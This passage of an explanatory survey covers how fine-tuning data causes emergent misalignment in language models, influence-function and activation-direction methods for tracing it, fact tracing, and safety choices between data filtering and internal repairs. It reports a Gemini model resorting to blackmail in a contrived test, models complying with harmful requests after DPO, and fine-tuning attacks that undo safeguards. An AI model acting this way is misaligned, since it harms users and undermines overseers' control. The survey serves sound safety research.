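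The shared structure may also be broader before fine-tuning than after. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that, in the original model, the reckless-versus-careful directions for four subjects, including code, overlapped strongly. That study used a different model and method of finding directions, so it doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. Pretraining may create a common persona structure that fine-tuning on different datasets then uses in different ways.

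### The structure of the dataset

The medical, financial and sports datasets differ in subject, but all consist of advice. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied subject and task separately. They combined the same three subjects with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) to make 12 harmful datasets. They fine-tuned a model on each dataset and tested it on all 12 combinations.

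Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. It was usually highest when the test task matched the training task. It transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because replies in both can tell the user what to do. Models trained on medical and financial advice learned the same task, which could explain why they share a direction with each other but not with a model trained on insecure code.

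Askin and colleagues found a similar pattern in an artificial language, where they could set exactly how similar the tasks and subjects were. Misalignment also spread further across subjects when the model had learned the task well. They suggest that a model uses the same computations for a familiar task in every subject, so changing those computations in one subject changes them in the others. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only six artificial tasks, and they did not look for the shared computations inside the model.

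Prompts also differ in how much room they leave for a harmful but coherent answer. A question about a risky investment leaves much more room than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics. Misalignment rates were higher on prompts that a language model had rated as leaving more room. A dataset can therefore appear harmless because the test prompts left little room for harmful answers.

Differences in response length between datasets can also mislead an investigator. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and the misalignment had almost disappeared after 35 steps. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports very fast realignment at first, but mainly because the datasets differed in response length. With lengths equalized, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. This doesn't show that length explains the GPT-4o result, but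 it is a reason to match the length of good and bad examples before attributing an effect to their content.

### Which examples matter, and to which model

The career-advice dataset is a good test of explanations based on training data. Every example is bad advice on the same subject, so neither subject nor task can explain why some examples matter more than others. Paulo and colleagues built φ from graded replies to 44 questions, with ten replies per question, using the workaround described earlier for measures that have no gradient.

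As described earlier, removing a fifth of the examples by influence moved the misalignment rate from about 45% to about 40% or almost 55%, depending on which fifth was removed. Training on small selections had larger effects. With a selected 5% of the data, the rate ranged from about 20% to about 60%. Training on only the most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points below it. The rate mostly rose with predicted influence across the tenths in between, so the ranking is informative there too.

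Many of the most influential examples are absurd. One tells a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer to spend six months watching home renovation shows. Another tells a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential examples include milder errors, such as recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence. Both were moderately correlated with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence.

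This appears to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The difference may come from the graders, because Wang and colleagues counted satirical or absurd replies as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more such replies.

Influence scores may also partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. Some of the difference in broad misalignment could therefore come from how well the models learned to give bad career advice.

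**Harmfulness and influence.** Paulo and colleagues tested whether a developer could skip attribution and instead delete the data that looks most harmful, as rated by WildGuard, an open safety classifier. Removing the 20% of the career advice that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change misalignment, and removing the 20% it rated least harmful raised the misalignment rate only to about 47%.

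They repeated the test on a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC (the probability that a method ranks a random bad example above a random good one) of 0.9998. EK-FAC influence scores had an AUC of only 0.917. Yet filtering by influence reduced misalignment slightly more, even though WildGuard removed more of the bad examples. The examples that EK-FAC removed evidently contributed more to misalignment on average, so accuracy at detecting bad advice is a poor substitute for testing a ranking by retraining.

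The same examples influence some models more than others. Paulo and colleagues compared scores across ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, all of which became misaligned on the same data. On car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and educational advice, some pairs had negative correlations. Correlations between seeds of the same model were much higher, at 0.75 to 0.85.

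Noise explains only part of the disagreement between models. If scores from different seeds correlated at 0.8 for every model, we could correct for noise by dividing the correlations between models by 0.8. Correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 would rise to about 0.4 to 0.75, and negative correlations would stay negative, so most of the disagreement would remain.

Retraining supports the same conclusion. Paulo and colleagues found that filtering OLMo's training data with other models' scores usually had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own. Scores from a model in the same family did not consistently work better than scores from another family. A published list of the worst examples would therefore help other developers somewhat, but each would do better to compute its own.

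### Using the direction to rank the data

*Concept Influence* combines the two accounts by using the strength of a direction as φ. Let v be a direction in one layer and a(x) the layer's activations on a test reply x, so that the concept's strength is f_v(x) = v·a(x). The estimated effect of giving training example z more weight is

I_v(z) = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This is the influence function derived earlier, with the sign for adding weight to an example instead of removing it. (Leaving out the minus sign, as the paper's version does, would reverse the ranking.) A high score means that training on z should strengthen the concept in the model's replies.

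Computing this score requires gradients for every parameter, but a series of approximations reduces the score to a projection onto v. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the parameters, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, ∇f_v(x) = J(x)ᵀv and ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀg.

1. Ignore curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score becomes −vᵀJ(x)J(z)ᵀg.
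2. Replace J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix as well, which leaves −v·g.
3. Replace −g with a(z) − a(z′), where z′ is the same prompt with the model's own answer instead of the training answer. The result, v·[a(z) − a(z′)], is the **projection difference**, which earlier work on persona vectors had introduced.
4. Drop the model's own answer. This leaves v·a(z), the **vector filter**.

The third step is a heuristic. The vector −g points in the direction that would make the training answer more likely. The difference in activations should point roughly the same way, but it may not.

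The fourth step can change the ranking. Suppose v represents malice. One training answer has a strength of 3 along v, and the model's own answer to that prompt has a strength of 1. For a second prompt, both answers have a strength of 4. The vector filter ranks the second example higher, 4 to 3. The projection difference ranks the first example higher, 2 to 0, because the model's own answer to the second prompt is already as malicious as the training answer, so training on it would change the model little.

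The approximations are much faster. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference took 142, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and an ordinary influence function took 1,161. The last two figures don't include the time to compute the inverse curvature.

To compare the four methods, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each with half sound and half flawed examples: political opinions, medical advice, code, and grade-school arithmetic. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the top or bottom of the ranking, retrained, and had a language model score the replies for "evil" from 0 to 100. Concept Influence changed the score most on all four datasets. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice.

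In most cases, the rankings from the three methods that use v agreed with one another more than those from the two projection methods agreed with those from ordinary influence functions. The rankings from the two methods that use gradients, Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, had correlations between 0.37 and 0.45, except on medical advice. So the choice of φ and the use of gradients each changed which examples ranked highest.

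Simple projection did well when the training data resembled the harmful replies, as medical advice and opinions do. It did badly on the flawed arithmetic, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. In one such example, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the answer gives the total as 144 instead of 72. Nothing in that text suggests malice, so its projection onto an evil direction is probably close to that of a correct solution. Training on such answers still raised the evil score, and influence functions found them more reliably than projection did.

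Vetter and colleagues saw the reverse with web documents, which strongly activated the misalignment features, although training on them did not produce misalignment. Together, the two studies show that activating a direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for strengthening it through training.

On ordinary data, the simplest method did best. The team fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Training on the full English portion raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Toxic conversations presumably activate an evil direction, which would help projection detect them. But the evil scores are all very low on a 100-point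 scale, and part of the improvement could come from training on far less data.

### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

Both accounts of the cause can be true. Many different examples can strengthen the same direction, which would explain why a random 5% of the career advice is enough and why models trained on medical and financial advice develop similar directions. The pattern holds less well across formats, since insecure code leads to misalignment through a different direction.

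The second formula above, −vᵀJ(x)J(z)ᵀg, also suggests how two models can share a concept and still respond most to different examples. The direction v represents the concept. The other terms depend on how each model processes an example and how badly it predicts the answer, which can differ even when both models represent malice in much the same way. Simple projection replaces J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix, so it discards part of what makes the ranking model-specific.

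The accounts do conflict over which examples to remove. Ranking by projection and ranking by influence give different predictions about the same retraining run, measured by the same φ, which meets the standard for a real disagreement. On the flawed arithmetic data, the influence ranking predicted the retraining result better. This is evidence against the assumption that harmful examples activate the direction, but not against the direction itself, because Concept Influence used the same direction and performed even better.

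Accurately ranking training examples by influence may not be enough to fix the model, since filtering by influence still left misalignment at about 40%. Paulo and colleagues note that their scores can't reveal interactions between types of examples, and homeopathic learning shows that adding clean data can backfire.

Sometimes no list of examples would identify the cause. Askin and colleagues trained student models to match a misaligned teacher's next-token probabilities on replies written by either of two teachers. One teacher had learned to misbehave in medical tutoring, the other in summarizing sports texts. They then scored the students on four kinds of prompts.

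| Teacher that supplied the probabilities | Replies by the tutoring model | Replies by the summarizing model |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring model | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Summarizing model | 12.8% | 16.4% |

Changing the replies shifted the student's average misalignment by at most 4 percentage points, while changing the teacher shifted it by 35 to 40. An investigator who read only the replies would therefore miss most of the cause. The choice of data mattered more in other experiments. For example, the student picked up much less misalignment when the training prompts were math problems.

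None of these studies ran the crossed experiment described earlier, which would connect the two accounts most directly. An investigator could run it on Paulo and colleagues' filtered models by finding the persona direction in each group of models, ablating it, and checking whether the gap of about 15 points between the most and least misaligned groups disappears.

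## Facts and grammar: influential sentences that do not state what was learned

Nobody knows in advance which pieces of bad career advice should make a model misaligned, so it is hard to tell whether a surprising influence ranking is wrong. Facts and grammar are easier to check because a researcher can find the training sentences that state a fact or use a construction, remove them, and see whether influence functions would have found them.

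### A test with known answers

Sindlinger and colleagues ran this test on small GPT-2-style models, which they trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. It has three steps:

1. Find the training sentences that contain the target, which is either a fact or a grammatical construction.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without the target sentences. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
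3. Rank the training sentences by their influence on each of those questions, and record how many of the top ten contain the target. This share is the precision at 10.

The results for grammar depended heavily on the construction.

| Construction | Correct | Incorrect | Best precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars. | There are all cars. | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | At most 51% |
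| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. | At most 51% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. | 30% |

Precision on facts was at most 35% for a model trained on openly licensed text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. Both figures are far better than chance, because each ranking included five million other sentences. K-FAC did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts.

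For reflexives, BM25, the word-matching formula, filled all ten places with target sentences, presumably because a word like "himself" is enough to identify them. It did worse than the best influence method on facts, but the scoring put it at a disadvantage. The team ranked sentences by the difference between their scores for a correct and an incorrect answer, and for BM25 that difference depends only on the answer's name. BM25 improved substantially when they used the correct answer alone.

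Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", because both link "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Others contained a phrase such as "capital of" with a different answer or with neither entity.

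The low precision for facts partly reflects how the team counted hits. They removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, as well as sentences that mentioned only one if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions in the corpus, but they counted only sentences with both entities as hits. Some of the apparent misses may therefore have been among the removed sentences and may have helped teach the fact.

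### Why filtering barely lowered accuracy on facts

Filtering lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points from 18.8% for the model trained on openly licensed text, and by 3.2 points from 20.5% for the Wikipedia model. These figures cover only facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the training data.

The net loss of only about 100 facts combines larger changes in both directions. The Wikipedia model answered about 660 of the 3,221 factual questions correctly, and the filtered model got 261 of those (roughly 40%) wrong. The filtered model must therefore have correctly answered around 160 questions that the original model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, removing the sentences about Warsaw could make the model more likely to answer "Prague" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic.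 Some of the gains and losses may also be noise, because the researchers trained only one model per condition and the data order differed between conditions.

About 60% of the known facts survived. The filter may have missed sentences that used an unusual name for an entity. Sentences about very common entities, such as France, also stayed in the data unless they mentioned the fact's other entity. The test was multiple choice, with about 32 options on average, so a model could often do well by combining a clue in the subject's name with how common each answer is. A tendency to favor an answer without having learned the specific fact is called a prior. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recalled facts whose two entities never appeared together. The researchers in that work attributed this to priors and to transfer from related facts.

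### Supporting a fact and changing the model

Earlier studies had found that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's answer. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) called finding the training examples behind a factual claim "fact tracing". They fine-tuned the model mT5 on sentences that stated facts it had not learned, and checked whether attribution methods ranked those sentences highly. They measured this by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting sentence. A method scores 1 if a supporting sentence always ranks first and 0.5 if the first one always ranks second.

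On real facts, BM25 scored 0.78 and the best gradient-based method scored 0.62. On invented facts about numbered entities, whose names appeared in several forms, the gradient-based method scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. The real facts favored BM25 because the questions shared many words with the supporting sentences, and because mT5 had probably seen some of the facts during pretraining and so had less to learn from the fine-tuning sentences.

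Two later studies also measured how much the selected passages affected the model. *TRAK* (2023), using the influence method of the same name, removed the passages and fine-tuned mT5 again. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used the influence method TrackStar with an 8-billion-parameter model. Retraining that model was too expensive, so they took one extra training step on each selected passage and measured the rise in the probability of the right answer.

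| Passages chosen by | Reciprocal rank, mT5 | Accuracy lost after removal, mT5 | Reciprocal rank, 8B model | Probability gained from one step, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence method | 0.42 | 34% | 0.37 | 0.90 points |
| BM25 | 0.77 | 10% | 0.59 | 0.41 points |
| Labels saying they state the fact | – | 12% | – | 0.52 points |

In both studies, BM25 was better than the influence method at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages chosen by the influence method had more effect on the model. They had more effect even than the passages labeled as stating the fact.

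The removal experiment is stronger evidence about learning than the single-step test, which measures what would change the finished model now. The earlier image-classifier experiments showed that this measure can rank examples very differently from other definitions of influence. The single-step test also favors gradient methods, because they estimate almost exactly what it measures. But the removal experiment covered only 50 questions and a small version of mT5, so the size of TRAK's advantage is uncertain.

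Chang and colleagues then examined the influential passages from the model's whole pretraining corpus. For moderately common facts, close to 40% stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the entities. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", but it may have guessed from the name. The top passage for that question was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Another passage stated that a Dutch writer was born in Amsterdam, which would help a model guess his native language.

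### How a model recalls a fact

The best-known internal account of factual recall comes from causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It is a form of the denoising described earlier. The researcher adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original activations at one token and a few neighboring layers. The effect of those activations is

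p(Seattle | noised subject, activations restored) − p(Seattle | noised subject).

In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some activations raised it to 0.47, those activations would account for about half of the drop. On average, the model's early to middle MLP layers had a large effect at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers store facts.

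*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) described factual recall in three steps. For example, the model should complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

1. **Enrichment.** Early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector at its last token. For "Iron Man", the words most strongly represented there included "Marvel" and "Stark".
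2. **Relation.** Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the end of the prompt.
3. **Extraction.** Attention heads in later layers use the relation to pick out the matching attribute, "Apple", from the enriched subject.

To test this, they blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to other tokens. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

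Both studies examined only correct answers, which a model can also reach by guessing. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) flagged 510 of the 1,209 prompts behind the original tracing result as likely to involve shortcuts, such as inferring a nationality from a name, and 365 as being about subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized.

They then built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, shortcuts and guesses. For shortcuts, they used made-up people, because the model could not have memorized anything about them. In GPT-2 XL, the expected peak in the middle MLP layers appeared only for exact recall. Guesses depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt, and no single position was decisive for shortcuts. When they mixed the three kinds in roughly equal numbers, the peak reappeared in the average, although two-thirds of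 the prompts came from sets without it.

Other work has found that the route varies by model and question. In Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to factual recall than MLPs did (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*). *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that depend on a date, such as who held an office in a given year. For most questions, the date affected the answer both through the subject's vector and through a direct route to the end of the prompt, and the two contributions added up.

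The layer that tracing identifies can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing identified layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". These are single examples, but they are a reason not to treat one traced layer as the place where a fact is stored.

### The traced layer is not always the best one to edit

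If tracing shows which layer of a model stores a fact, editing that layer should be the best way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They edited the facts with ROME, which changes one MLP layer, and compared the edits' success at each layer with the tracing effect there.

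Tracing results barely helped predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well on facts with stronger tracing effects (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

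Information about a fact may build up over many layers, and an edit in one layer may be able to override what the others contribute. If so, tracing would correctly show which activations carry the fact without showing where an edit works best. The tracing and editing results concern different interventions, so they don't conflict.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found mixed results in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing effects and editing success followed almost the same pattern across layers in one model, LLaDA (correlation 0.98), but not in another, Dream (0.33). The high correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit that fact. The two patterns can match well on average even if tracing a particular fact is a poor guide to where to edit it.

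A successful edit is also weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best edit at a given location and found that edits at random locations could change behavior as effectively as training the whole model. Checking one localization method against another doesn't solve the problem, because both could be wrong. *LACUNA* (2026) therefore chooses which parameters will store new information before the model learns it, giving researchers a known location to compare with.

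### Why the two accounts seem to conflict

In the internal account, the model looks up a stored association, such as the one between Paris and France. The influence rankings suggest that its answer depends largely on training sentences that do not state the association. Both could be true, since a model could build the association from many kinds of text. But the rankings could also be wrong, or the model might be guessing.

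Poor influence estimates probably explain part of the mismatch. Sentences that mention only one of a fact's two entities far outnumber those that mention both. Suppose that 50 sentences state a fact and 20,000 mention only one of its entities. If errors give a very high score to one in 1,000 of those 20,000, the resulting 20 sentences are enough to fill the top ten. Their presence there therefore doesn't show on its own that they taught the model the fact.

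Some estimation errors are easy to see. About 22% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia test were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame a normalization step that gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. For the wrong answer that the French word "Présent" is English, Chang and colleagues found that the top passages included a web page that repeated "English" many times. But such errors can't explain why removing TRAK's selections hurt accuracy about three times as much as removing the passages that stated the facts.

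A recent retraining experiment supports the view that models learn grammar from many weak cues. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that a filter identified as direct examples, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained. This lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, for every phenomenon in all five models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points.

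Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's evidence lowered it by 0.3, so the removed sentences were not just generally useful for grammar. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the effect either, because removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less. The influential sentences often contained part of the relevant structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" contains a reflexive, but not the relative clause that the filter required.

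However, what counts as indirect evidence depends on the filter. The reflexive test by Sindlinger and colleagues would probably have targeted that sentence. In their larger models, removing the target sentences lowered accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four constructions, so direct examples clearly mattered there. The researchers had deliberately chosen constructions that seemed likely to depend on specific sentences.

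For the five phenomena with enough examples to test, Dai and colleagues also found that removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. But they chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their high influence, so this comparison doesn't show that direct evidence matters less. The damage also tended to be greatest for phenomena the models had barely learned, where their preferences may have been easy to disturb.

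For facts, the most likely explanation seems to be a mixture of recall and guessing, and estimation errors make the mismatch look larger than it is. The mixture would explain why so many facts survived filtering, why influential passages often match only a name or an answer, and why causal tracing gives different results for recall and guesses. The three steps of recall also suggest how sentences that don't state a fact could help a model produce it. Text about Paris could train the early layers to enrich "Paris", text containing "capital of" could train the handling of the relation, and frequent mentions of France could make it a more likely guess. Researchers have not tested these links directly.

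One way to test them would be to sort the facts a model knows into exact recall and guesses, using the criteria of Saynova and colleagues, and then retrain the model without the sentences that state those facts. If the mixture explanation is right, the recalled facts should disappear more often than the guesses, and the middle MLP layers should contribute less to the recalled facts that remain. The guesses should mostly survive, and the sentences that influence them should mostly mention a single entity or a similar name. If both kinds disappeared equally often, that would be evidence against the explanation.

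The balance may also change with scale. Sindlinger and colleagues tested small models that knew only about a fifth of the facts their training data supported, so guessing may have played an unusually large part. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, although a gap remained even at 8 billion parameters.

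## Choosing which account to act on in a safety decision

Causal tracing can correctly identify the activations that carry a fact and still be a poor guide to where to edit the model to change that fact. Similarly, in a safety decision, an account that explains a behavior well may poorly predict the effect of a planned fix.

A working rule is to act on the account whose predictions held up when someone tried the planned intervention, and to respond to unresolved disagreement with more testing or a wider safety margin. Similarly, *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, treats attribution scores as supporting evidence about where influence concentrates, and retraining as the evidence that the data affects behavior.

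The account to act on depends on the decision.

| Decision | Account that describes the intervention | Evidence needed | If the account is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen data before training | Data | Retraining on the screened data, compared with random removals | The model learns the hazard anyway |
| Repair a trained model | Internal | The repair's effect on that model, including after further training | The hazard comes back |
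| Monitor a model in use | Internal | Misses and false alarms on realistic traffic | Harmful replies go unnoticed |
| Prevent a repeat after an incident | Internal for the current model, data for the next | Tests of the stopgap on this model, and of the data change by retraining | The next model repeats the incident |
| Claim that a hazard is absent | Neither alone | Searches that would probably have found the hazard | The developer drops safeguards it needs |

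### Screening data before training

The case for starting with the data is that this removes the cause, since an attacker can't recover dangerous knowledge the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons, using a public set of exam questions on relevant but harmless biology as a stand-in.

They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their stricter filter deleted all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final phase. A looser version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the final phase and kept about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

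O'Brien and colleagues then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, using the same number of tokens for each. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the exam that is hardest to guess, and they showed no visible loss of general ability. The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The team acknowledges that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect assembling expert data to be the bigger obstacle, since the exam and its documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

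This result looks much better than those of the earlier experiments on facts, in which most known facts survived the removal of individual sentences. One likely reason is that the biology filter removed whole documents on the subject, including much of the indirect evidence.

Filtering seems to work less well for propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two projects that filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a propensity requires no precise knowledge and can develop from many kinds of text. The redundancy of the career-advice data fits this explanation.

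Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) that deleting the examples responsible for a behavior can have almost no effect on it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example replies. The team studied two habits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Both habits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the replies, but not when the team used Olmo's original replies.

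The team then looked for the prompts responsible. In 734 of the 10,000, at least one of the two replies mentioned a date. Switching only these prompts to Olmo's replies removed the date confusion, while dropping them changed almost nothing. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. Models trained on Olmo's replies recognized the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the difference.

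After a deletion, the model apparently learns the same behavior from similar examples that remain, whereas a replacement trains it to do something else. Google DeepMind compares replacing replies instead of deleting them to swapping activations instead of setting them to zero. The results are preliminary, but they rebut part of the argument against fixing the data. The replies did cause both habits, and a developer who had tested only deletion would have wrongly concluded that they didn't.

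Replacing training data can also backfire. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on documents with deliberately false biology, the models' exam scores often rose. In homeopathic learning, clean examples can strengthen a trait. The developer therefore has to retrain with the exact change it plans to make.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, Goodfire, 2026) combines the two accounts by using a model's internals to choose the data. It examines a harmful behavior that nobody had planted in OLMo 2 7B. The model was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the accepted one more likely than the rejected one. Afterward, it complied with harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only when the request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

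For 150 such requests, they took the model's average activations on the new, compliant reply and subtracted those on the old refusal. The mean of these differences is a direction b for the change in behavior. For each training pair, they computed a similar difference d between the accepted and rejected replies, and scored the pair by cosine similarity:

score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ ‖d‖).

In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted reply typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The researchers changed the data in three ways, repeated the DPO training after each change, and measured harmful replies to 120 new prompts.

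| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Fall in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

Scoring all the pairs took about 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for a gradient-based method. The gradient-based method and a language-model judge were less effective when each removed 30,000 pairs, but more effective at the smallest number tested. Swapping the replies slightly lowered performance on math problems.

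This supports the view that the accounts work best together. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* goes further, suggesting that concepts inside the model can both diagnose bad preference data and guide a fix, possibly in the same training run, without a "guess-and-retrain loop". However, a direction can miss harmful data that doesn't resemble the behavior, as happened with the flawed arithmetic in *Concept Influence*. Someone who shares Goodfire's view could reply that most problems in preference data are easier to spot. But only retraining would reveal the exceptions, so skipping it seems unwise when the behavior is dangerous.

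### Repairing a trained model

The main argument for prioritizing the mechanistic account is that it describes the model people are using. Developers can also edit that model's activations or parameters without retraining it, and test an edit in minutes.

*Deep Ignorance* directly compares data filtering with an internal repair called circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains small add-on modules that make the model's activations on harmful text orthogonal to the original ones, while preserving its activations on harmless text. The two methods worked about equally well on ordinary prompts but had different weaknesses.

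| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the removed kind of biology | Resists | Fails much sooner | Resists |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Both attacks together | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Even benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, so the knowledge was evidently still in the parameters. This is a serious weakness for a model whose parameters are public. It matters less for a model that users can reach only through a company's servers, but the company would need to retest the repair if it fine-tuned the model again.

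Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports similar gaps in research on repairs. AI systems improved models' scores on alignment tests, but Anthropic cautions that these tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment and that abilities it didn't measure may have suffered. It also didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

A developer can also remove a direction throughout fine-tuning, as in the Qwen experiment described earlier. Successfully steering a finished model does not justify removing the direction during training, so the working rule requires a training run with the direction removed.

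*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that more than a decade of research on internal mechanisms has produced almost no practical results. It reasons that a large model occupies terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out nearly everything, including the unusual cases where risks often arise. It also cites a study of a 70-billion-parameter model in which researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, but those components did worse when the question format changed slightly.

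Google DeepMind's interpretability team conceded part of this in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025). The team had given up on near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It had also expected detectors built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team replies to the skeptics that very incomplete understanding has still been useful, and that researchers should judge their methods by performance on measurable tasks.

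The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Hendrycks and Hiscott favor studying and steering patterns of activity across many neurons, and these patterns include the directions behind most of the repairs described here. Their criticism applies mainly to explanations in terms of neurons and circuits. The point about unusual cases applies to directions too, because a repair that works on 44 test questions may fail on a new one.

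### Monitoring a model in use

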